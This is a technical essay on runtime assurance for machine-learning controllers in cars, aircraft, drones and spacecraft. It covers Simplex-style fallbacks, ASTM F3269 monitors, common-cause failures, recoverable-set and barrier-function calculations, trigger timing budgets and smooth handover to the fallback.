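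Synergistic Simplex gives the fallback the lane boundaries that the learned system detects. The fallback still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only eases off the throttle for one in the next lane. With this change, the car completed seven runs in ten, still without a collision.

Safety standards normally prohibit verified functions from using unverified data. Bansal and colleagues justify an exception for lane data with a graph of which functions depend on which. Neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output, so a fault confined to obstacle detection cannot reach the fallback through the lane data. They prohibit the fallback from using any learned output that the obstacle detector also uses, such as a preprocessed image, because a single fault in that output could cause errors in both.

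The remaining risk is that lane detection and obstacle detection fail at the same time. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a dangerous command, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when nothing corrects it, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the fallback. If both detectors are faulty, the probability of a dangerous command is

- *f*₁ with the original lidar fallback,
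- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) when the fallback uses lane data,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no fallback.

If all three probabilities are, say, 0.5, the results are 50, 62.5 and 75 per cent. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from the guarantee of both designs, since a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. But in their test system, lane and obstacle data come from a single end-to-end model that uses the same cameras and lidar, so heavy rain could spoil both. The graph shows that neither fault causes the other, but it does not show that they rarely occur together. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a child running into the road.

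Recent work on vision-based landing improves the monitors but does not provide a way to find the runway without the network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates the corners of the runway and a check that rejects positions incompatible with the runway's known geometry. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies three kinds of monitor to runway detection. One checks the operating conditions, another checks for inputs unlike the training data, and the third checks for abnormal behaviour in the model.

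Unlike a car, an aircraft can break off its approach and climb away, which requires airspeed, attitude and terrain data but no view of the runway. It then needs enough fuel to reach a place where it can land without the network. When perception is the problem, a manoeuvre that does not need it may be easier to verify than a simpler perception function.

### Causes that disable both functions

A fallback is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the learned component. Brat and Pai therefore require that whatever disables the learned component does not also disable the fallback, the same rule they apply to the monitor.

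Suppose, for illustration, that the learned component fails once in 1,000 hours and the fallback is unavailable once in 10,000 demands. If the two are independent, both fail together once in 10 million hours. But if one in a hundred of the learned component's failures has a cause that also disables the fallback, both fail together about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Making the fallback itself more reliable would hardly change this figure.

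Shared equipment is the easiest common cause of failure to find. The designer can trace every sensor, power supply and computer that the two functions use and separate them where possible. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, describes a design called BlueBox that runs the verified controller on isolated hardware. Weather is harder to design around. Fog affects a camera, a lidar and a pilot looking out of the window, so a human fallback is not automatically independent.

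The main and backup controllers can also share a software fault. *Systemization of Knowledge* describes a design called BFT++ that defends against this by sending each input to the backup a short time after the main controller. If an input crashes the main controller, the backup can discard it before processing it. The delay means that the backup works with older data. If the delay is a tenth of a second, for example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second will have moved two metres. The method also depends on a visible failure such as a crash, so it wouldn't catch an image that the network misreads while running normally.

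Installing a second copy of the network gives no protection against a fault in its design. *GURU* (2026), which summarises experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, identifies software faults shared by identical copies as the main concern for common-cause failure, and different designs as the established defence. Different networks may still fail together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that shared data and internal representations can create common failures in systems where learned models both choose actions and evaluate them.

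The learned component and its fallback unavoidably share some hardware. A car has one braking system, and an aircraft's learned autopilot moves the same control surfaces as its fallback. To prove that the fallback is enough, the developer has to assume that the shared hardware works, and needs separate evidence for that assumption.

### Ranking several fallbacks

Adding fallbacks closes gaps in coverage, but it also means that more than one fallback can act at many operating points. ASTM requires the monitor to select exactly one source, so the fallbacks need a clear order of priority, especially since several monitors may each recommend a different one. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that ASTM's committee left the form of that order open. The committee also discussed whether the monitor should consider if each fallback is available and working properly, but did not require this because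 it considered it too specific to each design.

The simplest solution is to use the fallbacks in a fixed order. In an example that an FAA software specialist contributed to the second edition of the standard, a machine-learning autopilot keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the wrapper switches to an automatic fallback. The pilot is the second fallback and can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke without waiting for the monitor to detect anything. This helps only if the pilot notices the problem in time.

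A fixed order works less well when hazards conflict. NASA worked with the FAA and the US Department of Defense on the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which must handle such conflicts, including in aircraft that fly without a pilot or a data link. Hook and Skoog describe it in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. Each monitor handles one hazard, such as terrain, other aircraft or the edge of the permitted area. When it detects a problem, it requests a manoeuvre and includes a rating of the consequence at stake. A component called the Moral Compass selects the request with the highest consequence, following predetermined rules about when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft. Another component translates the chosen manoeuvre into commands for an existing autopilot.

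If a drone's engine fails near its geofence, the forced-landing function might steer it to an empty field just outside the boundary, while the geofence function would turn it back towards a row of houses. If the geofence always takes priority, the drone will head towards the houses. Ranking the options by consequence can send it to the field instead, provided that the stored map shows the houses. NASA flight-tested conflict resolution between waypoint following, a geofence and ground-collision avoidance around a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle.

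Hook and Skoog prefer many simple monitors to a single complex one because simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify. But this makes the Moral Compass critical too, because it can override a correct request if its ranking is wrong. EVAA also has a second switch for degraded equipment, so that the safety monitors can still work when the aircraft is already in an emergency.

If several fallbacks are safe, the designer can rank them by performance. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two versions of the conventional controller, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one that usually recovered sooner. The monitor let the main controller continue as long as at least one version could still recover the robot, and it could switch from the slower to the faster during a recovery. In simulation, the robot drifted 0.44 metres on average before the monitor intervened,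 compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when it had only one of the fallbacks.

The combination did worse on the real robot. With the monitor looking ten steps ahead, the robot stayed within the one-metre limit in all 86 interventions when only one controller was available. With both available, it left the limit in three of 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. The team traced these violations to switching directly to the faster controller. Adding a second fallback creates transitions that need their own proof, even when each fallback is sound by itself.

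The ranking function may also be learned. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a ship on which a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, picks the fallback manoeuvre after a separate alarm. The model receives an image marked with numbered options and returns a number. If it takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the ship holds its position and notifies a remote operations centre. This default does not protect against a valid number for a dangerous manoeuvre. Since ASTM leaves the selection to the assured monitor, a designer who wanted to keep the model would have to verify every option before offering it, so that a poor choice could delay the ship but not endanger it.

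## Setting the trigger for passivation

Even a verified fallback can recover a system from only some states, so the monitor has to hand over control while the fallback can still prevent an accident. But if the trigger comes too early, the wrapper keeps cutting off a learned component that was working properly. To set the threshold, a designer has to decide what to measure, calculate how much room the fallback needs, and allow for delays and measurement errors.

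### Two meanings of leaving the envelope

When engineers say that a learned component has left its envelope, they may mean that the whole system is nearing an unsafe state, for example when a drone approaches its geofence. They may also mean that the component's inputs or outputs are unlike those its developers tested, for example when the drone flies into snow and there was no snow in its training images.

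Unfamiliar images and unsafe flight can each occur without the other. The network might fly the drone well through snow it never saw in training, far from the fence, or steer straight at the fence on a clear day, using images like those it learned from.

The two kinds of trigger rest on different evidence. A designer can use the drone's speed and braking ability to calculate how close to the fence it may safely fly. No such formula relates an image's unfamiliarity to the time left before a crash, so the designer has to find the threshold for unfamiliarity by testing. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that thresholds found this way are supported by empirical evidence, not formal guarantees.

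Monitoring the system's state is therefore the better choice where it is possible. Nagarajan and colleagues list limits that can be monitored this way, including altitude, speed, flight time and area of operation. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot check every property during operation. Some properties depend on physical states that no sensor measures or on what happens later, and others take too long to compute. If the network is the only component that can find the runway, signs that it is performing poorly may be the only warning available.

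Such signs can also appear before anything unsafe happens, which leaves time for a milder response. Zheng and colleagues suggest that as uncertainty grows, the system could first tighten the operating limits, then block individual actions, and finally transfer control to the fallback.

### What each kind of monitor observes and misses

| What the monitor checks | What it can catch | What it misses |
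|---|---|---|
| State of the whole system | Any approach to a measured limit, whatever the cause | Hazards that no trusted sensor measures |
| Learned component's command | An unsafe command before the vehicle responds to it | A normal-looking command that is wrong for the situation |
| Range and consistency of the inputs | Impossible values and many sensor failures | Valid inputs that the network misreads |
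| Similarity of the inputs to the training data | Unfamiliar objects and conditions | Mistakes on familiar-looking inputs |
| Operating conditions, through a separate sensor | Known causes of poor performance, such as low light | Causes that nobody has identified |
| The network's own confidence | Inputs that the network finds ambiguous | Confident mistakes |
| Output compared with an independent estimate | Large or sudden errors | Errors within the estimate's own uncertainty |

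Ferreira and colleagues describe several kinds of input that cause trouble for a perception network. An object may belong to none of the network's categories, as when a dog appears in front of a car whose network was trained on street scenes without a category for dogs. The network cannot give the right answer, so the recovery should not depend on getting a better answer. Familiar objects may also look different from those in the training data, as when a network trained only on pedestrians in summer clothes has to detect pedestrians in winter coats. An attacker can also create misleading inputs, for example by painting black lines on a road so that the network classifies them as lane markings.

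Networks also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey in 2024, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, got about 9 per cent of the test images wrong, even though they came from the same source as its training images.

Much of the research on monitors concentrates on detecting *out-of-distribution* inputs, those unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should instead judge a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Suppose a network gets 2 per cent of 9,500 familiar images wrong (190 errors) and 30 per cent of 500 unfamiliar ones (150 errors). A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only 150 of the 340 errors, and 350 of its 500 alarms would be unnecessary.

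The network's confidence is easy to monitor, but it can be high even when the output is wrong. Fenn and colleagues raise this problem about a design from the car industry that replaces an estimate, such as road grip, with a worst-case value when the network's reported uncertainty is too high. The design works only if the reported uncertainty is reliable, which it may not be when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

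The trigger can use an independent estimate instead of relying on the network to report its own errors. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space standards body, describes a spacecraft approaching another in orbit. A network estimates the distance between them from images. A Kalman filter, a conventional algorithm that predicts motion and tracks the uncertainty in its prediction, calculates upper and lower bounds for that distance. If the network's estimate falls outside these bounds, the spacecraft can use its other sensors alone or move away.

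For example, if the filter gives a range of 94 to 106 metres, the monitor will reject an estimate of 112. But it will accept 105 even if the true distance is 96. The designer also has to decide whether the filter may use the network's past estimates. If it does, a slowly growing error in those estimates can shift the bounds too, and the monitor may never detect it.

### Monitors that are themselves learned

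Developers often train a second neural network to detect unfamiliar images, but Fenn and colleagues object that developers then have to assure that network too. ECSS likewise advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". Another model with uncertain behaviour can introduce new failures.

ECSS still includes a check against the training data among its recommended tools. When the inputs are a few numbers, a developer can build this check without machine learning by recording which values and combinations appeared in training. Simple image properties are also easy to measure. For example, a worn camera may produce images darker than any in the training data, and a monitor can detect that by measuring brightness. A simple check for an unfamiliar object in a well-lit image is much harder to write.

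Whether a learned detector is acceptable depends on what it controls. Suppose a drone has a conventional geofence monitor and a learned image detector, and either can passivate the learned autopilot. If the image detector misses something, the geofence monitor still works. If it raises a false alarm, the drone switches to its fallback unnecessarily. The developer can benefit from the detector's warnings without claiming safety credit for it, provided that it cannot delay or block the geofence monitor.

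A detector that chooses between two sources is a different case. In another example from ECSS, a lunar lander uses a network to estimate its height and decide when to fire its engines. The lander wastes fuel if it fires them too early and crashes if it fires them too late. A conventional algorithm also estimates the height, but less precisely. If the two estimates disagree, the lander can check whether the current data resemble the network's training data and use the result to choose an estimate. An error in that check could make the lander use the wrong height, so the check needs as much assurance as the decision that depends on it. ECSS also suggests a simple rule that gives the conventional algorithm more weight as the lander gets closer to the surface.

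A separate sensor for operating conditions may remove the need for a learned detector. Fenn and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Jha and others object that the main system's perception will surely be better than the monitor's. Jha and others propose that the monitor use the same sensors to build its own model of the surroundings. Their objection is strong if the monitor has to understand the whole scene, but weaker if it only has to measure the light level. Sharing sensors also gives the network and its monitor a common cause of failure.

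### Safe states and recoverable states

A monitor that checks the system's state needs a precise definition of the states in which the learned component may stay in control. Let *x* be the state, such as a drone's position and speed. Engineers can write each safety limit as a function *φ*ᵢ(*x*) that is zero or positive as long as the system respects the limit. For a geofence, this function could be the distance left to the fence. The *safe set* contains every state that respects all the limits:

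*S* = {*x* : *φ*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *i*}.

These are the states within the predefined bounds. Now let *x*_f(*t*; *x*) be the state that the system reaches *t* seconds after the fallback takes over in state *x*. The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely:

*R* = {*x* : *x*_f(*t*; *x*) ∈ *S* for all *t* ≥ 0}.

The definitions follow Hobbs and colleagues, although they call *S* the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for sets like *R*. The car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour was in *S* but not in *R*.

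The recoverable set depends on the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues work out an example in which a vehicle moves at constant speed near a straight boundary, and its fallback is to keep turning in one direction. Let *d* be the distance to the boundary, *r* the turning radius, and *θ* the angle between the vehicle's heading and the direction pointing straight away from the boundary, measured in the direction of the turn. With the turning radius written in, their result is that the state is recoverable if

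*d* ≥ *r*(1 + sin *θ*).

Suppose an aircraft has a turning radius of 50 metres and its fallback always turns left. If the aircraft is flying straight at the boundary, it needs 50 metres of clearance. If it is flying parallel to a boundary on its left, it needs 100 metres, because the turn first takes it towards the boundary. If the boundary is on its right, it needs none. A fallback that could choose which way to turn would never need more than 50 metres, so improving the fallback can let the learned component operate closer to the boundary.

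The *viability kernel*, *K*, limits this improvement. It contains every state from which at least one possible series of commands would keep the system safe, so no fallback can recover the system from outside it.

The trigger must lie inside *R* because the system keeps moving until the fallback takes effect. Let *T* be the set of states in which the monitor leaves the learned component in control, and let *τ* be the total delay. For every state in *T*, all the states that the system could reach within *τ* must be in *R*, whatever the learned component commands in the meantime. The sets therefore fit inside one another:

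*T* ⊂ *R* ⊆ *K* ⊆ *S*.

Hobbs and colleagues' basic algorithm applies this idea over a single control step. It calculates the next state from the learned component's command and accepts the command only if that state is in *R*. This check is enough if the monitor receives every command in advance and the fallback can act in the next step. If the fallback needs longer, the monitor has to predict further ahead, as it did on Jäger and colleagues' real robot.

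### Finding the recoverable set

Braking and turning are simple enough to solve by hand. For more complicated systems, engineers can calculate the recoverable set before operation and store it, or have the monitor check during operation whether the current state is recoverable.

#### Barrier functions

Engineers who calculate the set beforehand often describe it with a single function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. They prove that the fallback keeps the system inside by showing that *h* never decreases at the edge while the fallback is in control.

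For a drone approaching a fence at speed *v*, with braking *b*, a suitable function is

*h* = 2*bd* − *v*².

If the drone accelerates at rate *u*, then *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(*b* + *u*). Under full braking, *u* = −*b*, so *h* stays constant. A drone that starts full braking at the edge of the set therefore stops exactly at the fence.

A *control barrier function* adds a condition that applies before the drone reaches the edge. It requires *h* to fall no faster than some multiple of its current value, *γh*, which limits the acceleration to

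*u* ≤ *γh*/2*v* − *b*.

Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and that *γ* is 0.5 per second. At 100 metres from the fence, the drone may accelerate at up to 3.25 metres per second squared. At 60 metres, it must brake at 0.75 metres per second squared or more, and at 40 metres, at 2.75 or more.

Hobbs and colleagues use this condition mainly in filters that adjust each command. A monitor that passivates the component could instead switch to the fallback when a command violates the condition. A larger *γ* lets the learned component run longer before the switch, but leaves less room to recover and so requires a more abrupt recovery.

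Finding *h* is the hard part. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the usual methods do not scale well to complex systems and may find a set much smaller than the true one. Using the smaller set is still safe, but the monitor will passivate the component in many states from which the fallback could have recovered.

#### Reachability analysis

Calculating a single future path ignores wind and errors in the model. *Reachability analysis* calculates every state the system could reach, given stated limits on these disturbances. If the whole set stays within the predefined bounds and ends somewhere safe, the starting state is recoverable. Jäger and colleagues used this method to test each cell of their robot's state space before operation.

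Some versions divide the states into a grid, which quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. A monitor that does the calculation during operation has to start only from the current state, but it must finish in time to act. Zheng and colleagues cite this kind of real-time reachability as a basis for switching decisions.

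To save time, the monitor can calculate a simple shape that is certain to contain all the reachable states. For some systems, this shape can be a box, which the monitor calculates by following only two opposite corners in a single simulation. The box may include states that the system cannot reach, so the monitor may act too early, but it will not act too late if the disturbances stay within their stated limits.

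The worst case is easy to find for the drone. Suppose it is 60 metres from the fence, give or take 3, and flying towards it at 15 metres per second, give or take 0.5. In the worst wind, it can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared. At worst, it needs 15.5²/(2 × 2.5), or about 48 metres, to stop and has 57 metres available, so the state is recoverable if we ignore delay.

#### Forward simulation of the fallback

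In every cycle, the monitor can also simulate what would happen if the fallback took over now, and leave the learned component in control only if the simulated outcome is acceptable. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system simulates its roll and pull-up this way, and triggers when the predicted path meets the terrain plus a safety margin.

Since a simulation cannot run forever, the monitor also needs a *backup set*, a smaller set of states that engineers have already shown to be safe indefinitely. For a car, this could be standing still in a safe place, and for a fixed-wing aircraft, loitering in a clear circle. The current state is recoverable if the simulated path stays within the safe set for *N* steps and ends in the backup set. Hobbs and colleagues note that a larger backup set allows a shorter simulation, so engineers can reduce computing during operation by doing more work beforehand.

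Simulation adapts easily to change. If a drone drops its cargo, the monitor can update the mass in the model and does not need a new stored set. But predictions become less reliable further into the future, and the path may leave the safe set between two simulated points. If the points are half a second apart, a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres between them, enough to cut across the corner of a no-fly zone without the monitor detecting it. Engineers can use shorter steps or add a margin that covers the gap.

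This method works even with a fallback planner that nobody has verified, because the monitor checks each plan before relying on it. If the planner fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check. Hobbs and colleagues cite a design in which the fallback planner is itself a neural network. The monitor must then passivate the learned component before the vehicle leaves the last safe path, and safety depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

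### The timing budget

The total delay has several sources. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard divides the time from measurement to recovery into four parts:

- **Input delay:** the time that the sensors and the input manager take to deliver the data.
- **Decision delay:** the time that the monitor and the switch take to act on the data.
- **Fallback delay:** the time before the fallback starts to manoeuvre the aircraft.
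- **Fallback response:** the time from the start of the manoeuvre until the aircraft is certain to stay within its limits.

The first three make up the response time, and all four together make up the recovery time. The designer sets the threshold far enough inside the limit to leave room for the whole recovery, and may add a buffer based on the risk assessment. Each fallback has its own delay and response, so a parachute and a climbing turn need different thresholds. The table of contents of the current edition lists an appendix with an example timing and latency requirement (ASTM, 2021).

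The numbers in this example are invented. A drone flies straight at a geofence, and an assured speed limiter outside the learned component caps its speed at 15 metres per second. The fallback brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The input delay is 0.15 seconds, the decision delay 0.05 and the fallback delay 0.2, for a total of 0.4 seconds. The measured position may be wrong by up to 3 metres.

- Braking takes 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 metres.
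- During the delay, the drone covers 15 × 0.4 = 6 metres.
- The position error adds 3 metres.

The monitor must therefore trigger when the drone appears to be 46.5 metres from the fence. The fallback response lasts 5 seconds, so the whole recovery takes 5.4 seconds.

Without the speed limiter, the learned component might accelerate towards the fence during the delay. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the drone covers 6.16 metres in 0.4 seconds and reaches 15.8 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes about 41.6 metres, so the threshold moves out to about 50.8 metres. The smaller figure is valid only if the limiter is outside the learned component, because the designer cannot rely on a failed network to stay below 15 metres per second, even if it was trained to do so.

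Some assumptions affect the result much more than others. An extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1.5 metres. If the drone is flying 1 metre per second faster than measured, it needs about 5.6 metres more. If wind or a weak battery reduces the braking from 3 to 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 7.5 metres more. Testing the brakes properly may therefore help a designer more than spending months making the monitor faster.

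### Persistence checks

A single bad measurement can trigger an unnecessary passivation. To prevent this, designers often add a *persistence check*, which makes the monitor act only after several bad samples. If random sensor glitches make one good sample in a thousand look bad, and the glitches are independent, the chance that three particular good samples in a row all look bad is one in a billion.

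Waiting for repeated bad samples adds to the delay. If the drone's monitor takes ten samples a second and requires three bad ones in a row, the third arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and the total delay rises from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. With the speed limiter, the drone covers 9 metres during the delay, and the threshold becomes 37.5 + 9 + 3 = 49.5 metres. Without the limiter, the drone reaches 16.2 metres per second before it starts to brake, so it needs more than 5 extra metres to stop.

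| Persistence check | Total delay | Threshold with speed limiter | Threshold without speed limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 s | 46.5 m | 50.8 m |
| Three bad samples in a row | 0.6 s | 49.5 m | 56.1 m |

Adding the check but leaving the threshold at 46.5 metres uses up the whole allowance for position error. The drone might then cross the fence even if every part of the wrapper works as specified.

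In practice, glitches are often correlated. A satellite signal that bounces off a building can shift the measured position for several seconds, so three bad samples in a row provide little more evidence than one. In such cases, checking against a different kind of sensor is more useful than waiting longer.

The check can also miss a fault that comes and goes, because each good sample resets the count. The monitor could instead act on any three bad samples out of the last five. In the slowest case, bad and good samples alternate, and the third bad one arrives 0.4 seconds after the first. The designer has to allow for this delay, so the drone's threshold with the speed limiter becomes 52.5 metres.

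Some faults require an immediate response. ECSS gives the example of a learned system that controls the pressure in a spacecraft's propulsion pipes and must never exceed the pipes' limit. A monitor can block a command that would exceed this limit as soon as it is issued, because the command is a definite number with no measurement noise.

### How early the trigger may be

Every allowance for delay or error makes the system trigger earlier. The designers of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system set a limit on how early it could trigger. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last, but it depends on pilots leaving the system on, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

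Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study that engineers used to find out what pilots would accept. Pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The engineers measured how much time remained before a recovery would only just clear the ground, and chose 1.5 seconds as the threshold. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system's action did not count as a nuisance if less time than that remained.

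The trigger therefore has to fall between 1.5 seconds and zero. If the terrain map and the sensors are so inaccurate that the safety margin takes up more than 1.5 seconds, no threshold can satisfy both requirements, and the engineers have to improve the data. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller margins for low flying, which reduces nuisance triggers but gives less protection.

The right balance between unnecessary and missed triggers depends on the consequences of each. Lift doors, for example, should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because an unnecessary reopening does little harm. According to ECSS, developers can also reduce triggers without moving the threshold by penalising the network during training for getting close to the limits, so that it learns to stay away from them.

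ASTM allows thresholds to be fixed or dynamic. A dynamic threshold, which changes with the situation, also helps avoid unnecessary switching. In the geofence example, a drone that slows to 5 metres per second needs a margin of only about 9.2 metres, including delay and position error. A fixed threshold of 46.5 metres would prevent it from inspecting a building 20 metres from the fence, while a threshold based on measured speed would allow the inspection. With a speed-based threshold, the monitor needs trusted measurements of both speed and position.

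This is different from accepting more uncertainty because a situation seems less risky. Researchers have proposed such adaptive margins for self-driving cars, partly because worst-case margins can make a car too cautious to be useful. Fenn and colleagues doubt that aviation authorities would accept them for critical functions. Aircraft rules require margins for unforeseen conditions, and a system that classifies its situation as low-risk may be relying on the same perception whose errors the margin is meant to cover. Small reductions in margins can also add up over the years until operations are much less safe than those the authority approved.

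The monitor must not trigger a fallback that would do harm. The F-16's system does not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It also stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Each exception removes the protection while it applies. An F-16 pilot can still avoid the ground during that time, but a drone without a pilot needs another fallback for those conditions or has to avoid them.

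## Disconnecting the learned component and handing over control

When the monitor triggers, the wrapper has to take control from the learned component without jolting the vehicle or leaving the machinery uncommanded. Brat and Pai report that ASTM requires exactly one source of commands at all times, a fallback output that is ready when selected, and transitions that adequately address transients (brief disturbances that a change of source can cause), timing, latency and stability.

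### Selecting one source and blocking the other

The handover begins when the monitor selects which function should take control. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that ASTM's committee chose to resolve conflicts between monitors at this stage so that the switch receives one unambiguous instruction. Designers may have the switch resolve these conflicts instead, but that makes the switch harder to verify.

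The switch then disconnects the learned component and engages the fallback. Too long a gap between these steps leaves the control surfaces without a valid command, while connecting the fallback first gives them two competing commands. A software switch can avoid both problems by changing the command source between control cycles. This is harder when the two controllers run on separate computers, because every actuator has to change over in the same cycle. Otherwise, the left and right control surfaces may briefly follow different controllers.

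The switch also has to block every route by which the learned component affects the vehicle. Suppose a learned autopilot commands the elevator and stores a target height that the conventional autopilot reads. If the switch blocks only the elevator command, the learned autopilot still controls the aircraft's height.

Each transition between modes needs its own rules. In the 2000s NASA tested a neural network that kept learning in flight on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. In *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) designed switching logic for three modes: conventional control, research control, and research control with a simulated failure of a control surface. They wrote separate logic for five of the six possible transitions and prohibited the sixth, directly from conventional control to a simulated failure.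 A wrapper with one learned component and two fallbacks also has six possible transitions.

### Having the fallback ready

A fallback that starts only when the monitor selects it may have to load its software, read its sensors and let its filters settle. If this takes 2 seconds, the drone in the geofence example travels another 30 metres before it brakes. Running the fallback in parallel, as Simplex designs do, avoids the delay but uses more computing power.

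A human fallback cannot be ready within one control cycle, so the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, adds an automatic step before the pilot takes over. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, its safety system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s and left its core unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run machine-learning models.

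The safety pilots can also disengage the AI themselves. Edwards Air Force Base reports that they did not need to during the X-62A's dogfight tests, so those flights do not show how well a handover started by the pilot would work in an emergency.

### Why the command jumps

A simpler fallback will often command something different from the learned component. If *u*_L is the learned component's command and *u*_F the fallback's, the command changes at the moment of switching, *t*_s, by

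Δ*u* = *u*_F(*t*_s) − *u*_L(*t*_s).

If the learned autopilot commands 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the fallback commands 3 degrees nose-up, the elevator command jumps by 7 degrees in one cycle at the handover. The jump is likely to be large after a fault, because the learned component's command is then wrong.

The fallback can also cause a jump when the learned component is working well. Many conventional controllers add up past errors so that they can remove a small but persistent one:

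*u*_F = *K*_p*e* + *K*_i∫*e* d*t*.

Here *e* is the difference between the target and the actual state, and *K*_p and *K*_i are fixed gains. Suppose the fallback runs in parallel with a target height of 1,000 metres while the learned autopilot cruises at 1,010. The error stays at 10 metres because the fallback's commands have no effect. If *K*_i is 0.01 degrees per metre-second, the integral term adds 6 degrees of nose-down pitch to the fallback's command in one minute. Control engineers call this *windup*. Running the fallback in parallel therefore removes the start-up delay but can make the jump larger.

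### Limiting the jump

One remedy is to match the fallback's initial state to the current command, *u*₀. At the moment of switching, the designer has the fallback replace its accumulated term with

*u*₀ − *K*_p*e*,

which makes its first command equal to *u*₀. This removes the jump, but it also gives the fallback a bad starting point if the learned component has just commanded full nose-down. After a wild command, it may be better to start from a trusted setting, such as the elevator position recorded in steady flight before the fault, and accept some jump.

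Another remedy is to limit how fast the command can change after the switch, which spreads the jump over a longer time and so delays full recovery. The following figures are calculated for illustration and use the geofence drone, which flies at 15 metres per second, brakes at 3 metres per second squared and had a threshold of 46.5 metres.

| Remedy | Added delay | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|---|
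| Fallback runs in parallel | None | None |
| Initial state matched to the old command, with the difference fading at a time constant of 0.5 s | Equivalent to about 0.5 s | About 7.1 m |
| Rate limit that brings in full braking evenly over 0.5 s | Equivalent to about 0.25 s | About 3.7 m |

The rate limit moves the threshold out to about 50.2 metres, and the matched state moves it out to about 53.6 metres. A designer who adds either remedy late in development has to recalculate the trigger.

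Engineers can also limit the learned component's command before the handover. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes why the NF-15B needed such a limit. The pilot had asked that disengaging the neural network never add more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways to steady flight. In simulation, the team made the network's pitch command run to an extreme and stay there (a *hardover*). A monitor with fixed limits disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the load to about 10.5 g.

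The team therefore added a "floating limiter", a moving window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed. The window itself moved much more slowly, so a command that kept moving in one direction reached the edge. The limiter disengaged the network if its command stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw. The limiter kept the same hardover to about 2.3 g. It was sometimes too strict, and with the largest simulated failures it could disengage the network within a few cycles.

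The 2006 flights support the design within the range NASA tested. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that pilots deliberately disengaged the system during hard turns and rolls, and that all the transients were benign. But the team had excluded larger simulated failures because a sudden return to conventional control could have caused too large a transient. Pilots also flew formation tests with wider spacing than normal in case the system disengaged unexpectedly.

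eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the US rule on autopilots for large aeroplanes, defines acceptable transients by their effects. Switching modes may cause only a minor transient, such as some physical discomfort for passengers. Disengagement in rare or abnormal conditions may cause a significant one, possibly with non-fatal injuries, provided that recovery does not require exceptional piloting skill. Passivation could count as either switching or disengagement. Designers would be wise to aim for the stricter limit, because a nuisance trigger can occur in perfectly normal flight.

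Gradually blending the two commands avoids the jump. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports tests, also on the X-62A, in which control moved smoothly from a human pilot to a backup controller near the edge of the safe region, and back when the pilot's actions were safe.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) offers blending as an alternative to a hard switch, but blending suits passivation less well because part of a faulty command still reaches the controls during the blend. This is hard to reconcile with ASTM's requirement for exactly one source.

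### What to do with the passivated component

Once the fallback has control, the designer can power the learned component off, reset it, or let it run with its output blocked.

| Treatment | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Power off | The component can no longer send commands | Engineers get no further evidence from it, and a restart takes time |
| Reset | Clears corrupted temporary memory | The same weights will repeat the same mistake on the same input |
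| Run with output blocked | Engineers can compare its commands with the fallback's | The block must be reliable, and the component's memory may become stale |

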